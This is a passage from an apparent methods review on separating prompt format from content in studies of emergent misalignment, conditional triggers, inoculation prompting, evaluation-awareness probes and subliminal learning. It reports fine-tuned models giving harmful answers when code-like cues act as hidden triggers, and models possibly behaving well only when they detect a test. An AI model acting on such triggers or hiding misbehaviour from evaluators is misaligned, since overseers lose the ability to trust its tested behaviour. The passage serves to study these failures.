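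Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the parts of the activations that could be predicted from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. New probes trained on the remainder had an accuracy of about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format accounted for the entire separation.

However, the accuracy would have fallen whatever the model represents. Consider only the part of the regression that removes the source. It subtracts from each activation $h_i$ the average for its source $s(i)$:

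$$r_i=h_i-\bar h_{s(i)}$$

The remainders $r_i$ therefore average zero within each source and, since each source contains a single mode, within each mode. (The study used ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates slightly, so the averages would only be near zero.) When every class has the same average, the best-fitting logistic regression, the kind of probe used here, gives every activation a weight of zero and does no better than chance. The subtraction would erase even a perfect representation of deduction, such as a number in the activations that is 1 for every deductive problem and 0 for all others.

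Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal, and they leave a version that removes only option count and response length for future work. The probe remained nearly perfect when they compared only the two benchmarks with four options per question, so option count cannot be the whole explanation. However, those benchmarks also differ in subject and style. Their report that option count alone predicts the mode with 33.3% accuracy looks wrong, because a rule that answers "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four would be right on two thirds of the problems.

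The steering experiment does not depend on the regression. Adding the direction from one mode to another corrected 40.0% of the answers the model had got wrong, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions. Of the 20 random directions, 5 did at least as well. With at most 15 problems, this is weak evidence that the direction has no special role. The study shows that 100% probe accuracy was not evidence for separate reasoning modes, but it does not settle whether Qwen has them.

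### Format as part of a bundled treatment

In a fine-tuning experiment, the researcher chooses the training data. Suppose one copy of a model is trained on bad medical advice and another on insecure code. In the diagram, the choice of dataset has arrows to the content and format of the training examples, and both of these have arrows to the model's later behaviour. Format is not a confounder, because it did not influence the choice of dataset. Comparing the two models correctly measures the effect of replacing one whole dataset with the other, but it cannot show which part of the dataset was responsible. The religious attendance study has a similar problem, because "attendance" covers different traditions, congregation sizes and styles of ritual, and even an unbiased average over that mixture is hard to interpret.

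Statistical adjustment cannot separate the effect of format from that of content, because each dataset comes in only one format. Researchers have to make new training data. One control dataset answers the same requests with secure code, which changes the content but keeps the format. Another changes only the request, so that users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. Li and colleagues kept the content and changed the format. For instance, they turned a question about whether a new exercise routine affects eligibility to donate blood into a request to complete a function, with the same bad advice in the code. Changing the format reduced misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

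If emergent misalignment needs both harmful content and a conversational format, removing either one could eliminate it, and their "shares" of the effect would add up to more than 100%. The results therefore don't show that format causes about half of the effect and content the other half. Converting the medical data to code also made the training prompts less like the test questions, which were still ordinary conversation. The model may have learned just as much from the code version but show it mainly when a prompt looks like code. Testing the same models on both conversational and code-like questions would help distinguish these possibilities.

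### Format as a mediator

A *mediator* lies on the path from exposure to outcome. Training on insecure code may make a model more likely to answer in code, and such answers may be more likely to contain something harmful. The diagram then has arrows from training to answer format, from answer format to harm, and directly from training to harm.

Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* explains why studies of obesity and death should not control for diabetes. Obesity causes diabetes, which raises the risk of death, so controlling for diabetes hides some of obesity's harm. The article cites a review that classed 34 of 97 studies as "possibly over-adjusted" in this way. The mistake often comes from habit. *Not always towards the null* (2026) reports that, in a review of studies of multiple risk factors, about seven in ten had adjusted every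 factor for all the others.

In several experiments, Dubiński and colleagues removed answers that contained code before counting the misaligned ones. Suppose a model gives 40 answers in code, 30 of them harmful, and 60 in prose, 6 of them harmful. The overall rate of harm is 36%, but it falls to 10% once the code answers are removed. The lower figure better suits a study of whether misalignment has spread beyond code, which was the aim here, though the higher one is the right measure of how much harm the training did in total. The researchers removed only incoherent answers for test prompts laid out as a web-application template, where code is a natural reply.

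Filtering can also make two groups of answers less comparable. Bulbulia warns that excluding participants who fail an attention check can spoil a randomised experiment if the treatment affects who fails. Removing code or incoherent answers carries the same risk, because fine-tuning can change which questions get such answers. The remaining answers from the fine-tuned model and its control may then come from different mixes of questions. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the rates before and after filtering and the number of answers removed from each model.

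### Format as a trigger

Format may also determine whether an effect appears at all. Epidemiologists call such a variable an *effect modifier*, and when the effect is nearly absent without a particular cue, that cue is a *trigger*. In the diagram, training and test format each have an arrow to the model's behaviour. An ordinary diagram shows only that both matter, so the researcher has to explain in the text that the effect of one depends on the other.

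Dubiński and colleagues use the term *conditional misalignment* for misaligned behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues, typically from the training data. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation in different proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture. They asked the fine-tuned models the eight usual emergent-misalignment questions with and without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that required the model to fill in a template and reply as a Python string.

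| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, standard prompt | Misaligned answers, Python-string prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers to the Python-string prompts, so the prompts alone do not cause misalignment. Other coding cues also increased misalignment in the fine-tuned model. Formatting the question as a code template tended to have the largest effect, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a more moderate one. The note changes the topic but not the layout, so layout is probably not the only cue that matters.

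Averaging over formats would be misleading here because the result depends on the mix of prompts. If 1% of users' prompts asked for a Python string and the rest were like the standard questions, the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code would give misaligned answers at most about 0.6% of the time. If half asked for a Python string, the rate would be about 11%. A study should therefore report the rate for each format separately.

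A study should also specify whether it compares rates by subtraction or division, a choice Bulbulia recommends making in advance. In the original emergent misalignment work, coding cues raised GPT-4o's rate from 20% to 65%. That is a larger increase in percentage points than the rise from under 0.4% to 22.3%, but a much smaller ratio (about 3 compared with more than 50).

Triggers need not involve format. In the experiment with poisonous fish recipes, every training example was a request for a recipe followed by a recipe, so the cue that distinguished harmful examples from harmless ones had to be the fish, not the layout. The effect varied between prompts. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers far less often to a user planning a seafood dinner with historical figures (1.4% of the time) than to a user bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 depended less on the cue and gave misaligned answers to several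 ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

In the original emergent misalignment paper, Betley and colleagues trained a model to continue lists of numbers with others that have sinister associations, such as 666. Dubiński and colleagues count this "evil numbers" dataset as an example of conditional misalignment, because the model gave misaligned answers mainly when the test questions were formatted similarly to the training prompts.

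A prompt format can still trigger misaligned answers after further training on harmless data, although the remaining effect may be small. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The rate of misaligned answers to the Python-string prompts fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate for standard prompts. But with 800 answers from each of three models, 0.41% is only about ten answers, and the clear cases came from two of the eight questions. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained under the coding prompt even after about 43,000 examples.

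### What a trigger implies about deep causes

A trigger refutes the claim that a deep cause produces transfer in every format, at least for the model in question, but the model could still have a persona that only certain prompts activate. Dubiński and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, in which fine-tuning creates "conditional personas". Their best evidence is that the triggered answers include extreme views and harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code, which a model that had only learned to write insecure Python would not give.

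But the model might have learned a slightly broader rule, such as giving bad answers whenever the prompt looks like a code template. That rule would produce much the same output without a persona. The training mixtures did little to discourage it, because the code in them was insecure and the harmless examples were conversation. Positivity therefore failed in the model's own training data. Adding secure code would supply the missing combination of code and harmless content, much as adding counterexamples to the training data mostly fixed BERT's reliance on matching words.

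Intervening on the model's activations could provide more direct evidence. A conditional persona would be more plausible if a persona direction became active only when the trigger was present, and if ablating that direction prevented the harmful answers while ablating random directions did not. The direction should also stay inactive when a model trained on secure code is given the same template. Otherwise, it may partly represent the template.

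### Inoculation prompting

A difference between training and test prompts can also lead to the opposite error, where a model has learned something but the test doesn't detect it. This is a particular problem for research on *inoculation prompting*, a technique for limiting what a model learns from flawed data. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove it when they use the model. They hope the model will associate the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it.

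Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting comes simply from changing the prompt between training and testing. Whatever the model learns, including what developers want it to learn, can become conditional on any fixed text in the training prompts. Inoculation therefore both adds an instruction with a relevant meaning and makes the training prompts differ from the test prompts.

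To separate the effect of a prompt's meaning from that of its format, Riché and Warncke trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." If only meaning mattered, these prompts should have had no effect. They suppressed at least some traits in five of the seven experimental setups. In a sixth, where the model learned to write in Spanish and in capital letters, they made the traits generalize better, and the remaining setup was inconclusive. Even a switch between two bland prompts could easily lead a researcher to underestimate how much misalignment transfers. When tested with "You are a helpful assistant," models trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt showed less emergent misalignment than models trained on it under "You are a helpful assistant."

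Riché and Warncke also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that no fixed wording could serve as the condition. In one setup, they wanted a Qwen model to learn to answer in French without also becoming playful. A fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits, while the rephrasings restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. In most other setups, however, rephrasing also brought back much of the unwanted behaviour. A further problem was that some inoculation prompts described the training behaviour so completely that the model could already produce it, which left little to learn.

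These experiments used one training run per condition. Riché and Warncke do not claim that inoculation works only by changing the prompt. They think that when it works well, it mainly suppresses the trait it targets. They could not determine how much of the effect comes from the prompt mismatch, and the amount seems to vary greatly between setups. They recommend including irrelevant prompts as a baseline and giving every model a similar change of prompt between training and testing. For example, a study could use one system prompt to train the baseline, another to train the treated model and a third to test both.

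Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the suppressed behaviour could return. Their dataset had 90 questions whose answers fit Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting instruction, among about 3,000 harmless examples. When asked for their name in that format, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. When the test had no system prompt, training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs. When the researchers used that prompt in the test too, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of the words.

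Another inoculation prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as "a well-known 20th-century person" might, gave a different pattern. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" stopped the model from claiming to be Hitler, although nearly all the wording was the same. Some paraphrases with quite different wording still triggered the claim, including one about "a notable figure from the 20th century". The trigger seems to have depended largely on shared words for the earlier prompt and on meaning for this one. Results from one inoculation prompt therefore cannot show which kind of cue models generally learn.

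The form of the training answers can matter too. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on false trivia answers written by another model, with an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. With the prompt restored at test time, 18.4% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to the emergent-misalignment questions were misaligned. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers included the other model's written reasoning, and 6.3% when the researchers deleted that reasoning but left the empty markers around it. Most of the drop therefore did not require the reasoning text, even if that text gave the model less cause to become misaligned by explaining the false answers as part of a game. The markers may have had their own effect, or the other model's answers may have differed when it reasoned first.

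Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, use the model's sensitivity to context. They assume that developers can identify a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. They pair these with varied ordinary prompts and everything else with the inoculation prompt, so that the model sees good behaviour in the contexts where it is supposed to occur. In their main experiments, clean examples made up 5% of the dataset, but the researchers repeated these to fill 25% of training. Across six combinations of models and traits, this reduced unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts and, on average, preserved more of the wanted behaviour than standard inoculation did.

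Repeating clean examples could explain such a result by itself, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained another set of models on the same examples, repeated equally often, with the inoculation prompt on all of them. These models did better than those trained with standard inoculation, but on average they still showed more of the unwanted behaviour and less of the wanted behaviour than the models that saw the clean examples under ordinary prompts. These last two groups differed only in the prompts attached to the clean examples, so the prompts must account for the remaining gap.

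## Experiments that separate format from content

When data lack some combinations of format and content, researchers can create the missing ones with a *factorial* design, which pairs every format with every type of content and so guarantees positivity.

### Reading a two-by-two design

Suppose a team fine-tunes four copies of a model on harmful or harmless content, in advice or code format, and then asks all four the same questions. The table gives invented rates of misaligned answers.

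| | Advice format | Code format |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | $A$ = 40% | $B$ = 10% |
| Harmless content | $C$ = 4% | $D$ = 1% |

The *main effect* of a factor is the difference it makes on average across the levels of the other factor:

$$\text{content}=\frac{(A-C)+(B-D)}{2}=22.5,\qquad \text{format}=\frac{(A-B)+(C-D)}{2}=16.5$$

The *interaction* is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other:

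$$(A-C)-(B-D)=36-9=27$$

The two rows would be identical if only format mattered, and the interaction would be zero if harmful content had the same effect in both formats. Harmful content adds 36 points in advice format and only 9 in code format. But it multiplies the rate by ten in both, so the interaction disappears if the team compares ratios instead of differences.

Researchers can also cross the format of the training data with the format of the test prompts. If surface similarity drives transfer, a model trained on advice should misbehave more on advice prompts, and a model trained on code should misbehave more on code prompts. This pattern can appear as an interaction even when both main effects are zero, because neither format has to produce more misbehavior overall.

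Main effects can mislead when the interaction is large. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment without fine-tuning by putting eight pieces of harmful advice into a prompt and then asking an unrelated question. When they presented risky financial advice to Gemini 3.1 Pro as documents to consult, 0% of its answers were misaligned, but 68% were when they added an instruction to continue in the same style. Harmless documents of matched length did not produce the effect. With one cell at 68% and the other three near zero, each main effect is about 34 points, although neither the harmful content nor the instruction has much effect alone.

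In the same study, advice laid out as earlier questions and answers produced about 30 percentage points more misalignment than the same advice laid out as documents. But the question-and-answer layout had no effect once Liu and colleagues labelled the pairs as examples to avoid. The effect therefore depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue, which is a difference in meaning rather than format. Several other models showed no gap between the two layouts.

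### The evaluation-awareness study

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Safety researchers care about it because a model that behaved well only during tests would pass them and still be dangerous. Some evidence for it comes from linear probes trained to separate benchmark questions from messages from real users. However, benchmark questions usually have a more rigid layout than users' messages, so a probe could succeed by recognising the multiple-choice format.

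Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this with four sets of prompts.

| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations |
| Deployment | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT |

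To produce the rewritten prompts, the model DeepSeek-V3 first sorted the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they required, because some messages can't sensibly become benchmark questions. It then rewrote the suitable ones, for example as multiple-choice questions with four options. It was instructed to preserve the user's task and not to mention an evaluation. Some rewrites came back with an answer already filled in, which Devbunova removed. A probe trained the usual way labelled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation" before this cleaning and 94–95% afterwards.

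The probe could also have relied on length, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT message had 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. This matched the lengths of the two sets used to train the standard probe, but the rewritten prompts remained slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

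The probes used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, and the other was trained on all four sets. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24. Other layers gave similar results.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
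|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

For the standard probe, the main effect of format is about 97 points and the main effect of context (evaluation or deployment) is about 2. For the probe trained on crossed data, the main effect of format is about 3 points and that of context is about 96. Devbunova also had ShareGPT messages rewritten in an academic tone without changing their layout. The standard probe labelled almost none of these "evaluation", so it was responding to layout rather than formal language.

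### Does crossing repair the probe?

The standard probe clearly failed, but the repaired probe's success is harder to interpret. Both sets of deployment prompts come from ShareGPT and neither set of evaluation prompts does, so the repaired probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT. Rewriting a message as a multiple-choice question changes its layout but keeps its subject, and people ask ChatGPT about different subjects than benchmark authors write about. Devbunova's test of the repaired probe cannot rule this out because the held-out prompts came from the same four sets.

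The repaired probe's perfect score on MuTual makes the problem look worse. The probe labelled every item "evaluation", but each item was only the opening line of a dialogue, without the rest of the conversation or a question about it. Such a line gives little sign that anyone is testing a model, and Devbunova describes these lines as only an approximation to a conversational evaluation. The probe's labels probably depend on something else that distinguishes the lines, such as their style, subject or short length.

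Both probes also labelled as "deployment" all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks that were not in their training data. If "evaluation" means that someone wrote the prompt to test a model, the repaired probe was wrong every time. We would expect this from a probe that had learned to recognise particular datasets. The result isn't conclusive, because many of these prompts are bare harmful requests that a real user might send, and the model may have no way to recognise them as tests.

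A stronger design would draw each of the four sets from several sources and test the probe on sources it had never seen. It would also rewrite the benchmark questions as casual messages, so that evaluation prompts from the same source appeared in both formats. Another option is to use matched pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that shared a task, style and length and differed only in whether the wording suggested a test or ordinary use, then applied it to four separate datasets. Matched pairs remove the source problem from the training data, but the probe may then depend on the chosen wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found this dependence to be a serious problem.

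### Moving the same content between formats

In their recasting experiment, Li and colleagues applied the same idea to fine-tuning data. They converted bad medical advice into code, along with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences. A question about what music the assistant likes became a request for a function called `preferred_music_style()`, which returned the original answer about out-of-tune recorder solos. They also turned insecure code into conversations in which a user asks for programming advice.

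The researchers report that misalignment fell for every model and dataset they tested, whether they recast advice as code or insecure code as advice. This fits poorly with their statement that the advice format produces more misalignment than the code format. If format were the main influence, recasting insecure code as advice should have increased misalignment.

A simple calculation shows what the drops might mean. Let $f$ be the advantage of advice format over code format, and let $r$ be whatever is lost when a dataset leaves its original format, in either direction. If the two simply add up, the losses are

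$$\text{advice to code: } r+f,\qquad \text{code to advice: } r-f$$

Suppose conversion itself causes a loss of $r$, and the change of format adds $f$ to that loss when a dataset moves towards code and subtracts $f$ when it moves towards advice. The two losses, $r+f$ and $r-f$, can both be positive only if $r$ is larger than $f$. Two datasets move towards code and one moves towards advice, so with equal weights the average loss is $r+f/3$. The reported average drop of 52.5% would then mostly measure the effect of conversion and only partly the effect of format.

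That reduced effect could have two causes. Rewriting might damage the data, for instance by making the examples more repetitive or the harm less obvious. Alternatively, harmful content might be most effective in the format it was written for, which would be an interaction between format and content. Rewriting also changed the content in at least one of the published examples. The original insecure code contains a faulty check on web addresses, with no comment about it. In the recast version, the assistant explicitly recommends the faulty check and dismisses the correct one as "unnecessary fussiness".

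Li and colleagues don't describe a control for the effect of rewriting itself. One control would be to rewrite the medical advice as different medical advice with the same errors. Another would be to convert the advice to code and back. The format would be responsible for the drop in misalignment if misalignment returned to its original level after the round trip, and the rewriting would be responsible if it stayed low.

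### Topic against type of request

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four types of request, which they call tasks:

- In *advice*, a user describes a situation and asks what to do.
- In *tutoring*, the user asks for an explanation of how something works.
- In *critique*, the user supplies a text, such as a draft message, and asks for an assessment.
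- In *summarization*, the user pastes a short passage and asks for a summary.

Each of the twelve combinations had 4,100 harmful training examples. A harmful summary, for instance, would leave out the warnings in a passage about putting all one's savings into a single stock. For each of three models, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on each combination and tested every copy on all twelve.

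Misalignment depended more on the type of request than on the topic. It was usually highest when the test prompts were the same type as the training prompts. The type of training request also had a large effect on overall misalignment. Averaged over all twelve test sets, the OLMo models gave misaligned answers 24% of the time after training on summarization and 63% after training on tutoring. By topic, the averages ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

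At least part of this gap could come from differences in the data. To collect enough harmful summaries, Askin and colleagues had to accept milder ones than they accepted for the other types. A summary also leaves less room for harm than advice does. They had a model label how much room each prompt in a separate set of 240 left for a coherent but harmful answer. Prompts with more room generally got more misaligned answers. They balanced those prompts so that each type of request had the same mix of labels. Training on a given type still tended to affect prompts of that type most, so differences in room for harm probably don't explain the pattern.

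### Is the type of request a surface feature?

This finding supports the surface explanation only if the type of request is a surface feature, but request types differ in both surface and deeper ways. A simple program could sort most of these prompts correctly by looking for "should I", "teach me how" or a long quoted passage. But the types also differ in what the model has to do, since advice recommends an action while a summary reports what someone else wrote. What counts as harmful differs too. A model trained on bad summaries has learned to omit warnings, while a model trained on bad advice has learned to recommend dangerous actions. In the grid, the layout, the function of the answer and the kind of harm all change together.

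Askin and colleagues built an artificial version of the grid that separates some of these. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on an invented language in which each "idea" can appear as several different strings of tokens. A topic is a set of ideas with rules for which can follow which, and a prompt is a sequence of ideas from one topic. A task is a rule for choosing the answer from that sequence, and every task has two possible answers, such as the last idea or the first. The researchers first trained the model to give one answer, then fine-tuned it to give the other for a single task and topic. The second answer stands in for misalignment, although nothing about it is harmful.

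In one of these experiments, the switch to the second answer spread almost completely to the same task in other topics. The rate of the second answer rose by 84 to 93 points in all five topics, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training topic. The switch spread unevenly to other tasks, with the rate rising by 59 to 78 points on one and hardly changing on another. The researchers explain the strong cases by noting that those tasks also select ideas by position or by counting. But the task that hardly changed also involves counting, so this explanation is incomplete.

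A second artificial world used four tasks whose rules overlapped with those of the trained task to known degrees, with Jaccard scores of 1.00, 0.78, 0.60 and 0.33. Each task had its own label at the start of the prompt and its own ending for the answer, so tasks with similar rules did not look alike. Transfer increased with the similarity of the rules. Shared labels cannot explain this increase, because every new task had a different label from the trained one. This is good evidence that something deeper than layout can cause transfer, at least in a very small model. Layout may still matter, because changing the task always changed the label, and the unfamiliar label may explain some of the sharp fall in transfer between tasks.

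Crossing the type of request with its layout could similarly improve the natural-language grid. For example, a request for advice could look like a request for summarization if the user pastes a passage in quotation marks and asks whether to follow it.

Askin and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that misalignment stays attached to a type of request. When they retrained the misaligned models on good examples from a single combination, most combinations brought misalignment close to zero for every type of request. For example, training on good summaries could undo the effect of training on bad advice. However, the models had received extensive safety training before the experiment, so almost any good example may be enough to restore their earlier behaviour.

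### Subliminal learning

Another approach is to choose training data that has nothing visible in common with the test. In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, one model (the student) picks up a trait from another (the teacher) through data that appears to be unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

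1. An instruction tells the teacher to love a certain animal, such as wolves.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about wolves.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In one experiment, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4% after training on number sequences. Lexical overlap cannot explain the change, because number sequences and questions about animals have no words in common. Number sequences can also transmit other traits. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), student models trained on them picked up a habit of answering in French after seeing a female name, and another student picked up a tendency to cheat at chess.

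The right control for subliminal learning is a second student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that such training can also change how often a student names an animal, so a comparison with the untrained student is not enough to establish the effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) uses this control and finds subliminal learning in all eight of its new training tasks.

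Surface similarity can still matter in this design. The trait came from the numbers, but the student showed it mainly when some of the text around the numbers was present again. In the wolf experiment, the student saw the same system prompt, which introduced it as Qwen, during training and testing. When Nief and colleagues left the system prompt out of the test, the rate fell to 12.9%. They had fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and switching those weights off only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. Subliminal learning sometimes worked with an empty system prompt, but then it depended on the tokens that mark the start and end of each message. Subliminal learning also disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

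The signal in the numbers may be simple. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tests whether the frequencies of the numbers are enough. The researchers replaced a teacher's sequences with resampled ones that kept less of the original data, and in four comparisons the students retained 46% to 72% of the effect. Those frequencies are a surface feature of the training data, because a program could count them without understanding anything, but the data does not share that feature with a question about animals. A surface feature can therefore carry a trait even when the training and test inputs do not resemble each other, so ruling out surface similarity does not rule out every surface explanation.

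### Separating the teacher from the data

In ordinary subliminal learning, the teacher is the source of the trait and also writes the training data. Askin and colleagues separated these roles through *distillation*, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The teacher only has to supply probabilities, so the text can come from anywhere.

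The researchers made two misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained on bad medical tutoring and the other on bad sports summaries. Each served as a teacher and also wrote answers to the same set of ordinary prompts. The table gives the students' average rate of misaligned answers on four of the test sets.

| | Text from the medical tutor | Text from the sports summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor as teacher | 52.8% | 51.7% |
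| Sports summarizer as teacher | 12.8% | 16.4% |

The main effect of the teacher is about 38 points, and the main effect of the text is about 1. The pattern across test sets also followed the teacher. This is strong evidence that the wording of the training answers did not cause the misalignment. But a misaligned teacher's probabilities are a much more direct signal than a list of numbers, so the experiment does not show that harmless-looking text alone would have the same effect.

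The training prompts affected how much misalignment the students acquired. In Llama-3.1-8B, distillation on a varied set of everyday prompts led to a misalignment rate of 71.5%, compared with 31.8% on mathematics problems, even though the mathematics set had more than six times as many examples. Nobody has separated two possible explanations for this difference. The researchers suggest that mathematics offers fewer opportunities to express misalignment. Surface similarity may also explain it, because the everyday prompts used the same four types of request as the test and covered health, finance and sport among other topics.

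The individual results also complicate the claim that the type of request matters more than the topic. The student model trained on the medical tutor's text gave misaligned answers to 74.8% of requests for medical advice and 45.2% of requests for financial tutoring, so the shared topic went with more misalignment than the shared type. Requests for medical advice may be easier to answer harmfully, and advice and tutoring are similar types of request. Which factor appears to matter more always depends on how different the chosen topics and types are.

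### Transfer of facts between languages

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can use facts learned in English when it works in Persian. The two languages use different scripts and share almost no vocabulary, so matching words helps little. But a model could still answer correctly in Persian without using what it learned in English. It may have read the fact in Persian, or guessed from a shallow cue, for example by choosing an Iranian city for someone with a Persian name.

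To block the first route, the researchers removed facts from the Persian text before training a 572-million-parameter English model on it. To block the second, they made the wrong answers similar to the right one. For an Iranian's birthplace, the wrong answers were other Iranian cities. The table shows accuracy in Persian on 500 facts, each with five possible answers.

| Persian training text | Similar wrong answers | Random wrong answers |
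|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences that contain both the subject and the answer | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence that contains the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| With those sentences replaced by neutral ones about the subject | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.4% |

The last row controls for the amount of text removed. Accuracy fell only when the missing text was about the subjects of the questions, so having less data did not cause the drop. The third row shows that deleting every sentence that mentions both Einstein and Princeton can fail to remove the fact that links them. The model can apparently still learn it from passages that mention them in neighbouring sentences.

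With both routes blocked, accuracy was 32.4%, or 32 more correct answers than the English-only model gave. A comparison within each model gives better evidence of transfer. After the strict removal, the Persian-trained model answered correctly in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it did not, a gap of 15.5 points. If this gap arose only because some facts are easier to guess, the English-only model should show a similar one, but its gap was 3.4 points. The difference of about 12 points suggests that some knowledge transfers, though not much.

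Shallow cues had a particularly large effect on facts about Persian subjects. Of those the strictly filtered model knew in English, it answered 55.2% correctly in Persian when the wrong answers were random and 25.0% when they were similar. The first result alone would have looked like successful transfer, but the model had little knowledge to transfer because English text rarely mentions most of these subjects.

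The strict removal may also have blocked some real transfer. A model that has never seen Einstein's name in Persian script must work out who the question is about before it can use anything it learned in English. Oji and colleagues restored the names in neutral sentences, but accuracy fell further, perhaps because the sentences were repetitive or because nothing in them connected the Persian name to the English one. Sentences that gave the name in both languages and no other facts would supply that connection without revealing the answers.

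## Negative-control training sets and evaluations

Oji and colleagues used a *negative control* when they deleted unrelated Persian text. A negative control repeats the main comparison without the suspected cause. If the effect still appears, something else must be producing it. Laboratory scientists have long used such controls, for instance by leaving the key ingredient out of a test. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen with popularising the term in epidemiology in a 2010 paper.

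### The two conditions

Epidemiologists usually cannot take the ingredient out, so they repeat the analysis with a stand-in for either the exposure or the outcome. Lipsitch and colleagues set two conditions for a valid stand-in:

1. There is no causal link. A negative-control exposure must not affect the real outcome, and the real exposure must not affect a negative-control outcome.
2. The bias is shared. Whatever might distort the main comparison must also distort the comparison with the stand-in.

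To check whether smoking explains a link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, for example, a researcher could repeat the analysis with lung cancer as the outcome. Smoking causes both cancers, so if we assume that coffee does not cause lung cancer, smoking would be the likely reason for any higher rate of lung cancer among coffee drinkers. Lightning injuries would not work as the outcome. Coffee does not cause them, but lightning does not strike smokers more often than other people, so finding no link between coffee and lightning injuries would not show whether smoking explains the link with pancreatic cancer.

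No statistical test can confirm the second condition, so researchers have to argue for it, but they seldom do. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of those papers, 43.5% did not specify the type of bias the control was meant to detect, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share that bias.

### Protection before the flu season

Many observational studies had found that older people vaccinated against influenza were much less likely to die during the flu season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested whether the vaccinated people were healthier to begin with. It followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people before, during and after each flu season. The table gives the risk ratios, where 1 means no difference.

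| Outcome | Before the season | During the season | After the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Death before the season is a negative-control outcome. It meets the first condition because a vaccine cannot prevent deaths from a virus that is not yet circulating. It meets the second because poor health raises the risk of death at any time of year, and people in poor health may be less likely to get vaccinated. Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die before the season and 44% less likely to die during it. The bias was large enough to account for all of the apparent protection, so the comparison could not show whether the vaccine worked.

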